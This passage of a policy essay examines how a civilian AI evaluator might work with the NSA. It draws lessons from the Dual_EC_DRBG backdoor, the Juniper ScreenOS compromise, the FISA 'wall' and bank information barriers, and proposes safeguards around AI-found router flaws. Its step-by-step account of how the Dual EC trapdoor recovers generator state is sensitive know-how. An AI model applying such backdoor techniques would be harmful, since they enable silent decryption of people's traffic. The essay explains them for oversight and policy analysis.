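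Separate roles also require a civilian agency that can reach its own conclusions. With $10 million a year and an acting director, CAISI will often have to rely on the NSA for expertise about hacking, and may be unable to question its advice. NIST has relied on the NSA before, when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted and that cryptographers suspected of containing a back door.

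## How the NSA influenced a NIST standard in the Dual_EC_DRBG case

In 1984 a presidential directive gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers that held sensitive but unclassified information. Many in Congress did not want a spy agency setting rules for civilian systems. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave the job of setting those rules to NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, and required it to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate.

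Two years later the two agencies signed a memorandum on cooperation. NIST agreed to ask for the NSA's help on all matters involving cryptographic algorithms. A working group with three members from each agency would review new security techniques before NIST made them public. Critics in Congress and in privacy groups said that the memorandum gave the NSA back much of the influence that the Act had taken away. A 2002 law kept the basic division of responsibility between the agencies. According to NIST, it makes NIST responsible for security standards for federal systems outside national security and directs it to consult the NSA.

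In the early 1990s, NIST proposed a digital signature method that the NSA had developed. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recall in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that supporters of a competing commercial method quickly accused the NSA of hiding a back door in the proposed method. Nobody has publicly shown that one exists. The case against Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is much stronger, and it starts with the mathematics.

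### How a back door could work

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, but computers have limited sources of true randomness. A pseudorandom number generator turns a small random value into a long stream of numbers. It computes each number from a secret value called its state. Anyone who learns the state can predict the later outputs and any keys a program makes from them.

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, where all arithmetic is modulo a large prime number. Two points on the curve can be added to give a third, and *sP* means *s* copies of the point *P* added together. A computer can calculate *sP* quickly even when *s* has more than 70 digits. Finding *s* from *P* and *sP* is called the discrete logarithm problem, and elliptic curve cryptography is secure only if this problem is too hard to solve in practice.

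The Dual EC standard fixes two public points, *P* and *Q*. If *x*(·) stands for the *x*-coordinate of a point, the generator produces an output *r* and then a new state *s* as follows:

- output: *r*₁ = *x*(*s*₁*Q*)
- next state: *s*₂ = *x*(*s*₁*P*)

Suppose an eavesdropper knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. From the output *r*₁ she can reconstruct the point *R* = *s*₁*Q*, because the curve's equation gives the missing *y*-coordinate. There are two candidates for it, but both lead to the same answer. She then multiplies by *d*:

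*dR* = *d*(*s*₁*Q*) = *s*₁(*dQ*) = *s*₁*P*, so *x*(*dR*) = *s*₂.

She now has the next state without having learned *s*₁. An example with ordinary numbers shows why this works. If *Q* is 5 and *d* is 3, then *P* is 15. A state of 7 gives an output of 7 × 5, or 35. Multiplying that output by *d* gives 105, which is the same as multiplying the state by *P*. Anyone could find the 7 here by dividing 35 by 5, but on the curve that division is the discrete logarithm problem, which only someone who has *d* can avoid.

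Whoever chooses the points *P* and *Q* can easily pick a secret number *d* and multiply one point by it to get the other. A designer who wanted to prove good faith could instead derive *Q* from a public procedure that leaves nobody knowing *d*.

The real generator discards the top 16 bits of each 256-bit output, so the eavesdropper has to guess them. She needs at most 2¹⁶ (65,536) guesses and can check each one against later traffic. Each additional byte she cannot see multiplies the work by 256. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) report in *Dual EC* how long this search took in experiments on widely used encryption software. The experimenters substituted their own points because the *d* for the official points is not public.

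| Visible bytes of one 32-byte value | Guesses needed, at most | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2¹⁶, about 65,000 | Under 3 seconds on 16 processors, for one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library |
| 28 | 2³², about 4 billion | About an hour on the same machines, for another version |
| 26 | 2⁴⁸, about 280 trillion | Near the limit of what is feasible |
| 20 | 2⁹⁶, about 8 × 10²⁸ | Out of reach |

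### How NIST came to approve it

John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, was one of the standard's two listed authors. Emails and drafts that came out years later show how much he depended on others for the part on Dual EC. In a draft passage on its security, he wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from two colleagues or "one of the NSA guys".

In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson answered that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key", and that private key opens the back door. Johnson added that *Q* could have been generated in another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had missed the significance of Johnson's answer at the time.

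Two researchers at Certicom had discovered the attack by January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the private standards body working on a parallel text. According to Kelsey, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for government certification. NIST could have met that request by allowing the NSA's points as an option and recommending fresh ones to everyone else. Instead, it added an appendix on generating new points, advised users against doing so, and certified only products that used the NSA's points.

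NIST published the standard in June 2006, with Dual EC as one of four generators. Academics had already shown that Dual EC's output was measurably biased, a serious fault in a random number generator. The obvious remedy was to release far fewer bits at each step, but NIST kept the full output. Releasing fewer bits would also have closed the back door, as the table shows.

Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow presented the attack publicly in August 2007. The security writer Bruce Schneier then urged people not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST left the algorithm in place and wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers. That was a poor reason to keep it, because a person can hold them without leaving any evidence.

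RSA Security had made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, which other companies built into their products, even though most cryptographers assumed nobody would choose a generator thousands of times slower than the alternatives. In September 2013 The New York Times, drawing on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the preferred or default choice. RSA denied that it had ever made a contract intending to weaken its products.

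NIST advised the public to stop using Dual EC within days of the September reports. It dropped the algorithm from a draft of the revised standard in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015.

### What the NSA has and has not admitted

NIST now acknowledges that the NSA provided the Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm. Kelsey (2014) told fellow cryptographers this in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, and said that NIST had many reasons to reject or modify the algorithm.

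Former and serving NSA officials have conceded less. Richard George, who was technical director of the agency's defensive side until 2011, said in a 2014 talk that the NSA wanted Dual EC for its own use. He said he had expected nobody else to adopt something so ugly and slow, and had told the standard's authors that others could use any parameters they liked. That account is hard to reconcile with the certification rule, which required everyone else to use the NSA's points. In January 2015 Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, wrote in a mathematical society's journal that the agency should have dropped its support once outsiders had shown that a trapdoor was possible, and called its failure to do so "regrettable".

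Neither man said that the NSA had planted a back door or kept *d*. As of mid-2015, Bernstein and colleagues had found no public comment from the agency on the certification rule, the instruction to Johnson or the payment to RSA. *d* has never become public. Project Bullrun, a website where several of the researchers published their analysis, leaves open whether Dual EC was created with a back door. The leaked memos, the veto on a safer *Q* and the certification rule make an innocent explanation unlikely, but they are circumstantial evidence.

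### The 2014 review

NIST's director asked the institute's outside advisory board to examine what had gone wrong. The board recruited seven experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, and Vint Cerf of Google. Their remit was limited to NIST's procedures, so they could establish why NIST had accepted the algorithm but not why the NSA had offered it.

*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, praises NIST for being open with the reviewers and accepts its reconstruction of events as honest. The committee mainly recommended that NIST be free to seek the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". For this, it wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers, involve outside researchers, and prefer open competitions where suitable. It also asked NIST's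 leaders to review their obligation to consult the NSA and request changes wherever it hindered independent work. Rivest was blunter in his individual report, which Threatpost quoted. He thought that few users might have suffered from Dual EC itself, but that the damage to NIST's credibility was "considerable" and that other standards developed with the NSA now needed critical review.

NIST responded with NISTIR 7977, which describes how it develops cryptographic standards. It published drafts in 2014 and 2015 and the final version in 2016. The document commits NIST to principles such as transparency, openness and technical merit, describes its dealings with the NSA, and provides for regular reviews of old standards and public comment on drafts. NIST also released thousands of pages of records and, according to its list of review materials, its memorandum of understanding with the NSA. From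 2016 it ran an open competition for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Teams of mostly academic cryptographers designed the winning algorithms and spent years publicly trying to break one another's entries.

These reforms make it harder to insert an unexplained constant into a standard. They did not end NIST's duty to consult the NSA, and ending it would have had drawbacks. In 1995 the NSA made a small change to a hash function it had designed for NIST two years earlier. It said the change corrected a flaw but did not explain the flaw. In 1998 two French researchers published an attack that worked on the original version but not on the corrected one. If NIST had refused all unexplained advice, it would have kept the weaker function.

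An evaluator that can check the NSA's advice does not have to choose between trusting it and ignoring it. CAISI will face the same choice with AI tests. Suppose an NSA specialist recommends leaving one family of routers out of a hacking test because the results would be misleading. She may be right, or her colleagues may be using a flaw in those routers. If CAISI has enough expertise, it can run the test both ways and compare the results. Otherwise, it can only take her word, as Kelsey took the NSA's.

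### How intruders reused the weakness at Juniper

The NSA uses the term NOBUS ("nobody but us") for weaknesses that it believes only it can exploit. In theory, Dual EC fits the description well, because the back door is useless to anyone without *d*. The experience of Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, shows a gap in that reasoning.

In 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen devices, which organizations use to encrypt links between offices. Juniper used its own *Q* instead of the NSA's and meant to pass the output through a second generator to hide it from eavesdroppers. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered dozens of versions of ScreenOS and found that the second generator never ran. It was supposed to run in a loop with a counter starting at zero, but the counter was already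 at its final value, so the program skipped the loop and sent out raw Dual EC output.

Each device sends a random value unencrypted at the start of a connection, and the same release lengthened that value from 20 bytes to 32. The attack would have been infeasible with 20 bytes. Thirty of the 32 bytes came from a single point on the curve, which is the best case for an attacker. Juniper's own engineers seem to have made all these changes, and the company has not explained why they were made or how it generated its *Q*.

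In 2012 somebody broke into Juniper's source code and replaced *Q* with another point. The only other change the intruder needed to make in the generator was to a matching test value. Juniper's official releases contained the intruder's point from then until December 2015, and whoever held the corresponding *d* could silently decrypt the traffic of Juniper's customers, including the US government. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack worked by buying a NetScreen device, installing their own *Q* and decrypting test connections using only each connection's recorded traffic.

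Testing the device's output would not have exposed the swap, because the numbers still looked random. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS without noticing that the second generator never ran. When Juniper discovered the intrusion, it first restored its old *Q*. It agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' results.

Reuters reported in 2020 that Juniper had told members of Congress that a national government, which it did not name, was behind the change. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Reuters that the NSA had once acknowledged writing a "lessons learned" report on the affair but later said it could not find the report.

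The intruders could replace the algorithm's public constant with one whose secret number, *d*, they knew, so they never had to discover anyone else's. Most software flaws that AI models find are even easier for outsiders to exploit, because they require no secret number. For example, anyone who discovers one of the 14 login flaws in the invented router test can use it at once.

### The curve seeds and the limits of suspicion

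After the Snowden reports, people re-examined the other constants that the NSA had given NIST. The most important were the seeds of the elliptic curves that NIST standardized in 2000. Each seed is a string of 20 bytes, and its hash determines the number *b* in the curve's equation. An agency that secretly knew of a rare class of weak curves could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

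The NSA had given no explanation for its seeds. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who produced them, told Bernstein in 2014 that he had hashed a humorous English sentence but had forgotten it. When the security engineer Steve Weis asked for the records in 2019, NIST replied that it had none, according to Weis's published correspondence, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. Volunteers searched for the sentence for years, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding it.

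Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced in October that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that Solinas's program had started from the clock, not from a sentence. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure himself and got the published seeds. The seed for P-256, the most widely used of the curves, comes from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

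This leaves very little room for manipulation. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA could have chosen any of them as the starting time, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds from each, it would have had about a billion options, or 2³⁰. The best-developed theory of a planted weakness, which Bernstein and Lange described in 2017, needed about 2⁷⁰, roughly a trillion times as many. The procedure also yields about as many valid seeds that NIST never published, and nobody knows why the program skipped them. Valsorda's estimate already allows for the skipped seeds.

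Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the doubts had held back adoption of the curves. The distrust was reasonable after Dual EC, but the NSA had apparently chosen the curves' constants in good faith, and nobody could show this for twenty-nine years. A dated note in NIST's files describing how the constants were chosen would have settled the matter quickly.

However, a fair choice of seed does not prove that the curves are strong. On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that leading AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, but the agency did not describe them.

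Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes from the advisory's wording that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure because the NSA already preferred larger curves in its earlier guidance. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report in Tsai's (2026) collection, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

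If Valsorda is right, the problem probably lies in 256-bit curves generally, and a different seed would not have avoided it. The NSA would then have used the AI companies' finding for defence, by warning the public about a weakness it could have secretly exploited. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA did exploit the weakness for a decade, and warned the public only because AI models could now find the attack too. His main evidence is that the NSA removed P-256 from its list of approved algorithms in 2015, but a cautious agency might have done that for other reasons. Publishing the attack would show whether the curves are weak, but not when the NSA first knew.

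## The wall between intelligence and criminal investigators

A civilian evaluator that draws on the NSA's expertise will have people from both agencies working on the same problem. The government could separate them by job, so that testers and defenders can use a finding but operational units cannot see it. The best-documented American barrier of this kind is what officials came to call "the wall". From the 1980s until 2002, the Justice Department used it to keep foreign intelligence surveillance apart from criminal prosecution. Restricted information still got through, and the wall also blocked sharing that it was never meant to prevent.

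### A purpose limit on surveillance

To wiretap a suspect in an ordinary criminal case, the FBI has to show a judge probable cause to believe there was a crime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created a second route, meant for spies and international terrorists. The FBI has to show a secret court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The target learns of the surveillance only if prosecuted, and even then usually cannot read the application. A prosecutor without enough evidence for a criminal warrant might therefore be tempted to use the intelligence route.

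The Act tried to prevent this by making a senior official certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was foreign intelligence, which judges took to mean the primary purpose. Prosecutors could still use evidence of a crime that the surveillance happened to turn up. But if prosecutors had taken a central role in the investigation, a trial judge might throw the evidence out, or the FISA court might refuse to renew the surveillance.

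The same information was often useful to both intelligence and criminal investigators. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2002) gave the example of a terrorist's flying lessons, which are both foreign intelligence and evidence of a crime, "differentiated primarily by the persons using the information". Information about a router flaw can also serve more than one purpose, depending mainly on who uses it.

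In 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. Its agents had consulted prosecutors extensively while repeatedly certifying to the court that they wanted intelligence. Richard Scruggs ran the Justice Department's intelligence policy office, which presented the FBI's requests to the court. He feared that a judge would see this as abuse, and proposed that agents get his office's permission before contacting prosecutors. The FBI and the department's Criminal Division objected, and Attorney General Janet Reno issued a compromise in July 1995. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* sets out its main rules:

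- The FBI had to notify the Criminal Division when facts reasonably indicated a significant federal crime.
- Prosecutors could advise on how to keep a prosecution possible, but could not direct or control the surveillance.
- The FBI had to log its contacts with the Criminal Division, and the intelligence policy office could join consultations in FISA cases.

When a criminal investigation ran alongside an intelligence one, a screener, usually a squad supervisor or a lawyer in the field office, read the raw intercepts and passed on only what might be evidence. In some of the largest terrorism cases, the FISA court took over the screening, and nothing could go to prosecutors without its approval.

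### How the wall leaked

Starting in March 2000, the government told the court that in four or five cases FBI staff had passed FISA information to criminal squads and prosecutors in New York without permission. In September it admitted errors in some 75 applications related to major terrorist attacks. Some falsely stated that the target was not under criminal investigation, and others hid unauthorised sharing. The inspector general's wider count came to about 100 applications.

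Some FBI field offices did not maintain the wall in practice. Surveillance applications described separate intelligence and criminal squads, but all the agents were on one squad, and the supervisor who screened the intercepts ran both investigations. In New York, the FBI had assigned different agents to the intelligence and criminal investigations, but the agents then worked on each other's cases.

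The court learned of these breaches because the Justice Department reported them. The judges barred one FBI supervisor from submitting further affidavits, but in May 2002 they still had no explanation of what had gone wrong. The public learned of the errors that August, when three senators released the court's opinion, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2003, an internal investigation concluded that nobody had committed misconduct and attributed most of the errors to poor training, missing rules and a lack of resources.

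### How it stopped too much

Some agents ignored the wall, while others treated it as a ban on sharing. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004), a chapter of its report on the September 11 attacks, describes how the intelligence policy office acted as gatekeeper, a role the 1995 procedures had denied it. The office threatened to stop presenting the FBI's warrant requests unless it could control what prosecutors received. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that too much sharing could be a "career stopper". Agents came to believe that they could not share any FISA information with criminal investigators, and later that they could not share any intelligence at all.

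Grewe's 2004 study for the commission, *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing*, explains part of this drift. The 1995 rule concerned who controlled an investigation, but the intelligence policy office, and eventually the court, began to treat mere contact between agents and prosecutors as a sign of improper control. Contact is easier to observe than control, but discouraging it also stops useful conversations. The specimen clause under which everyone who reads an AI finding must leave offensive work carries the same risk.

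Attempts to correct the misreading failed. In 1996 officials drafted a memorandum to tell staff that the procedures did not forbid communication, but apparently never sent it. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that too little information was being shared. Reno twice rejected reforms in late 2000 because not all the offices involved had agreed to them.

After learning of the errors, the court required everyone who read certain FISA material to sign a form acknowledging the limits on sharing. One FBI supervisor said staff called it "a contempt letter". During the investigation into the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, several FBI specialists did nothing but track these forms.

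The NSA added restrictions of its own. The attorney general had asked for a warning label on reports from the surveillance of three people overseas. The NSA found it hard to tell which reports the order covered, so in December 1999 it labelled everything it reported about Osama bin Laden. A year later it labelled all its counterterrorism reports. Criminal investigators could not see a labelled report without permission.

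#### Two future hijackers

In January 2000, intelligence agencies tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, a member of al-Qaeda, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. On June 11, 2001, an FBI analyst showed photographs from that meeting to the New York agents investigating the Cole bombing. The agents asked who the men were and why someone had been following them. The analyst had found NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents knew from an earlier case. The reports carried the NSA's label, so she did not share them or ask for permission to do so. A CIA analyst in the room knew that Mihdhar had an American visa, but nobody asked him about it and he did not mention it.

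In late August the FBI analyst learned that Mihdhar had entered the United States on July 4. She asked the New York office to find him. When one of the Cole agents offered to help, she told him that the wall kept criminal agents out of the search, although the NSA had already approved sharing its information with him. The agent replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that the search went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to act. Two weeks later, Mihdhar and his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

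The commission thought a larger search might have found the two men, though the investigators would have needed luck as well as skill. Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed the 1995 procedures. Grewe disagreed, because those procedures covered only the sharing of information from the FBI's own intelligence investigations with prosecutors. They did not apply to NSA or CIA reports, or to sharing between FBI agents.

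The analyst misread the rules, but the wall's design made such a mistake likely. Staff feared losing their jobs if they shared too much, and nobody seems to have faced a comparable penalty for sharing too little, so an analyst who was unsure of the rules had good reason not to share.

### How the wall came down

Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. Before the Act, the law required foreign intelligence to be "the purpose" of FISA surveillance. The Act changed this to "a significant purpose" and expressly allowed intelligence and criminal investigators to coordinate. The FISA court nevertheless ordered the Justice Department to keep following the 1995 procedures. In March 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft replaced them with rules that widened information sharing and let prosecutors advise on starting, running and expanding surveillance. In May,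 the court accepted the wider sharing but rejected the advisory role for prosecutors.

The government, the only party to the case, appealed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which had never heard a case in the Act's 24 years. In November 2002 the review court ruled for the government, concluding that neither FISA nor the Constitution had ever required the wall. Sales (2010) points out in *Mending Walls* that other laws could still restrict sharing, including the Privacy Act and the law that set up the CIA.

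An AI developer relying on a staff barrier should expect similar pressure after a disaster. The developer may have no part in an agency's decision to change its internal procedures, just as the people the wall protected had no formal part in the appeal that removed it.

### Barriers in banks and filter teams

Banks separate staff for a similar reason. The department that advises on a takeover knows about it before the market does, and the bank's traders could profit from a hint. A 1988 federal law requires American brokers to write and enforce policies against the misuse of inside information. Banks typically give the departments separate managers and files, and a compliance office checks trades against a confidential list of companies the bank has inside information about. If the advisers need an analyst's help, the compliance office records that she has "crossed the wall", and she stops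 publishing on the company until the information is public or out of date.

Studies disagree about how well information barriers work in finance. Massa and Rehman (2008) found that mutual funds bought more shares in companies that had borrowed from a bank in the same financial group, and profited. Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) found little sign that investment banks' brokerage arms or clients traded on secrets from takeovers, share issues and loans. Both studies used records of trades and holdings, but researchers have no such records of an intelligence agency's break-ins.

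However, regulators can punish a bank for neglecting its barrier without proving that anyone used a secret. In 2006 Morgan Stanley agreed to pay a $10 million penalty for failing to monitor trading in a very large number of accounts. A testing agreement could likewise treat a missing access log as a breach, whether or not an operational unit had used a flaw.

Prosecutors use *filter teams* when agents seize files that may contain confidential lawyer-client communications. The team, made up of agents and lawyers from outside the investigation, reads the files first and passes on only what the investigators may see. It normally follows a written protocol, stores the files separately and does not discuss them with the investigators.

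Appeals courts have accepted some of these teams and rejected others. In 2006 the Sixth Circuit refused to let a government team make the first selection from subpoenaed documents, because its members might make mistakes or favour the prosecution. The court cited an earlier case in which investigators had received tapes of a defendant talking to his lawyers. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit stopped a team from reviewing a Baltimore law firm's files, partly because it was a judge's job to decide what was confidential. Two years later the Eleventh Circuit approved a protocol under which the owners of the files reviewed them first, and the team could release disputed items only with the owners' consent or a court order.

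A developer could ask for similar treatment. Before CAISI sent the invented prompt for finding router flaws to another agency, the developer would learn who would receive it and have two days to object. Someone other than CAISI or the receiving agency would settle disputes. Urgent warnings to defenders would be exempt, as in the specimen clause.

### Separating AI testers from operational units

These cases suggest what a barrier around the CAISI tester's work would need.

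| Feature | Lesson behind it | In the router case |
|---|---|---|
| Separate managers and duties | FBI squads were separate only on paper | Nobody supervises both testers and operational staff, and an outside inspector compares duty rosters with access logs |
| Narrow labels that expire | The NSA labelled every counterterrorism report | Labels cover the prompt and unrepaired flaws, and a flaw's label ends once most owners have installed the fix |
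| A screener with a deadline | The FBI's gatekeeper could stall indefinitely | If the screener does not answer a defender within a day, the defender gets the file |
| A record of crossings and a cooling-off period | Banks restrict analysts who cross the wall | A specialist who reads the prompt stays off offensive router work for an agreed time |
| A duty to warn | FBI staff feared punishment mainly for sharing | Withholding a flaw that criminals are exploiting is as serious a breach as leaking one |
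| No steering | Prosecutors could not direct surveillance | Operational staff may not choose which routers the model examines |

Without the rule against steering, an operational unit could persuade CAISI to examine the router that a foreign ministry uses. Even if CAISI shared only its conclusion, the unit would then know where to point its own model. Defenders may want CAISI to test the same router because American hospitals use it, so CAISI should record who asked for each test and why.

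Job titles are a poor guide to which side of the wall someone belongs on. Grewe notes that an FBI lawyer who had once been a prosecutor could freely advise intelligence agents, while the same advice from a current prosecutor would have caused concern. The cooling-off period should therefore apply to an NSA hacker who returns to her old job after being loaned to CAISI, even though she counted as a tester there.

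With these features, a barrier could plausibly keep the 14 router files from an operational unit for the weeks that repairs take. This is most likely to work if the two groups are in different agencies and an outsider can inspect both. The barrier is much less likely to stop the idea behind the prompt from spreading.

The barrier would delay defenders. If one screener needs a working day for each file, the last of the 14 files would wait almost three weeks. Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws, which would take the same screener about 40 years. Each flaw would therefore have to go straight to the manufacturer and to defenders such as CISA, while the screener handled the prompt and requests from everyone else.

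The barrier could also separate two people who each have half the information needed for a warning. An operational analyst may see foreign hackers using a malformed message to enter hospital networks, without knowing that CAISI has a file on the same flaw. She would not ask for it, just as nobody asked the CIA analyst about Mihdhar's visa. A rule could require her to report such attacks to the screener, who would look for a matching file and warn the hospitals without showing it to her. That would work only if the screener knew enough about routers to recognise the match, and testers, defenders and operational units all want to hire people with that skill.

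## Defence and offence inside the NSA

At the NSA, the people who defend networks and the people who break into them work for the same director, so any barrier between them has to be inside the agency. President Truman set up the NSA in 1952 to break foreign codes and protect American ones. Later presidents have kept the two jobs together, despite advice to split them.

### Why one agency does both

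The two missions have separate legal bases. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, makes the NSA responsible for collecting signals intelligence, meaning foreign communications and other electronic signals. FISA adds court supervision for some of this surveillance, mainly where it takes place inside the United States or targets Americans. The defensive mission covers national security systems, the government networks that hold classified information or support military and intelligence operations. From 1990 until June 2026, its legal basis was National Security Directive 42, which made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of those systems.

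The work itself is harder to divide into defence and offence. Suppose the NSA ran the invented router test. A specialist would prompt the model, read the code it flagged, and confirm that a malformed message got past the login check. She would take the same steps whether she wanted to protect a Pentagon network or enter a foreign ministry's. Her work would differ only afterwards, when she would either help the manufacturer repair the flaw or turn it into an attack that nobody notices.

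This overlap is the main argument for keeping the missions together, since few people can do the work. Defenders also learn from spying what to look for. If the NSA sees foreign hackers preparing to use a malformed message, its defenders can search Pentagon networks for it that day, without asking another agency for permission to read the report. The missed chances before September 11 show how much harm such a delay can do.

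The best-known case for splitting the NSA's defensive work from its offensive work came in December 2013 from a review group of five former officials and law professors, which President Obama had appointed after the Snowden leaks. The group argued that operational staff who can enter a network through a flaw in a router may not want the manufacturer to fix it. It also argued that senior managers notice successful spying more readily because it produces intelligence, whereas good defence usually means that nothing happens. Finally, companies and academics doubted that the NSA was committed to defence, and a separate organisation might win back their trust.

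Other governments have made different choices. Germany's information security office grew out of a cipher office in the foreign intelligence service and became a separate civilian agency in 1991. Britain kept its defenders inside GCHQ but in 2016 gave them their own public identity, the National Cyber Security Centre.

### The reorganisations

For years the NSA housed its defenders in an Information Assurance Directorate, apart from the larger Signals Intelligence Directorate. The review group advised Obama to make the defensive directorate a separate agency within the Defense Department. It accepted that experts learn by doing both kinds of work, and wanted the new agency to keep collaborating with the NSA. The split would therefore have changed who directed and funded the defenders more than whom they talked to, and the two agencies could still have shared information about a router flaw,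 for example.

Obama did not adopt the proposal. In February 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, instead announced NSA21, a reorganisation that merged the two directorates into a single Directorate of Operations. Rogers had complained of "walls of granite" between them, and wanted the people who tracked foreign hackers to work beside those who defended against them. Critics feared that the smaller defensive side would lose its independence.

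The NSA partly reversed course in October 2019, when it opened a Cybersecurity Directorate to revive the defensive mission and give companies an obvious contact. It did not rebuild the old division, because it wanted the directorate to combine foreign intelligence with cyberdefence. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* describes the directorate, now under David Imbordino, as working on both intelligence collection and defence. A use clause that let "the Cybersecurity Directorate" read the 14 router files would therefore not limit access to defenders.

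The NSA's AI unit belongs to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the agency's office for working with companies. General Nakasone announced it in September 2023 as the AI Security Center. TheBlaze's *NSA to launch AI Security Center to oversee development and integration* reports that he wanted it to become the NSA's focal point for using foreign intelligence to develop, among other things, methods of evaluating AI security. In 2026 the NSA renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center, to match the administration's term for AI. On the unit's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the NSA describes its task as protecting AI systems from theft, attack and manipulation, and promises "a hacker mindset". Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA also took on the separate job of judging how well AI models hack. It is not public which NSA unit does this.

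The NSA's director also commands US Cyber Command. The military built the command beside the NSA at Fort Meade in 2010, and it relied on the agency's people, networks and tools. The review group wanted to end the practice of one person holding both jobs as well. Defenders of the arrangement say one officer can quickly decide whether to keep listening on an enemy's network or attack it and lose the source. Under a 2016 law, the Pentagon cannot separate the two jobs until its leaders certify that doing so would not endanger Cyber Command's effectiveness.

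Because the NSA and Cyber Command share a head, the officer whose agency judges a developer's model also commands people who would like to use it. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, is responsible for bringing AI into both offensive and defensive operations. He told Axios that existing military rules, such as those protecting hospitals and schools, would apply if the command trained a model "to go hack an entire country". He also ruled out attacks without human oversight. The rules he cited limit what the command may attack, but they don't restrict where it gets its methods.

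### What NSPM-12 changes

On June 12, 2026, President Trump replaced the 1990 directive with the memorandum NSPM-12, *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (The White House, 2026). The NSA's director remains National Manager and has many of the same duties, such as setting cryptographic requirements, evaluating equipment, and circulating information about threats to national security systems and vulnerabilities in them. The NSA must tell an agency's chief information officer before it examines that agency's systems for weaknesses.

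The larger change is to who can give orders. A 2022 memorandum from President Biden had let the NSA director, as National Manager, issue both emergency and standing directives to the agencies that run these systems. NSPM-12 rescinds that memorandum too. The director keeps the emergency power and could, for example, order agencies to disconnect a router that foreign hackers were exploiting. Standing directives now come from the Committee on National Security Systems, which a member of the National Security Council staff chairs. Its four members represent the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office and the NSA. The NSA also supplies the committee's permanent staff, so it will probably have more influence than one seat in four suggests.

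The NSA's formal authority over other agencies shrinks a little, while its defensive duties stay broad. NSPM-12 does not separate the agency's defenders from its intelligence staff, or stop it from using a flaw it found while protecting a Pentagon network to spy on someone else's network. Section 9 would make it hard to read such limits into the text, because it forbids carrying out the memorandum in a way that would "impede the conduct or support" of military or intelligence activities.

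If one of the 14 routers is in a Pentagon network, the NSA's duty to circulate information about vulnerabilities would help the Pentagon, but it would not oblige the NSA to tell the manufacturer or the hospitals that own the same router. Officials use a separate review to decide whether to disclose individual flaws.

### How the NSA came to use Mythos

The NSA's use of Mythos in 2026 is the clearest public example of one AI model serving both defence and offence. Anthropic chose roughly 40 organisations to receive Mythos Preview in April, and they mostly used it to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems. Anthropic named only 12 of them. A source told Axios that the NSA was among the rest, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was trying to cut Anthropic off in a dispute over limits on military use.

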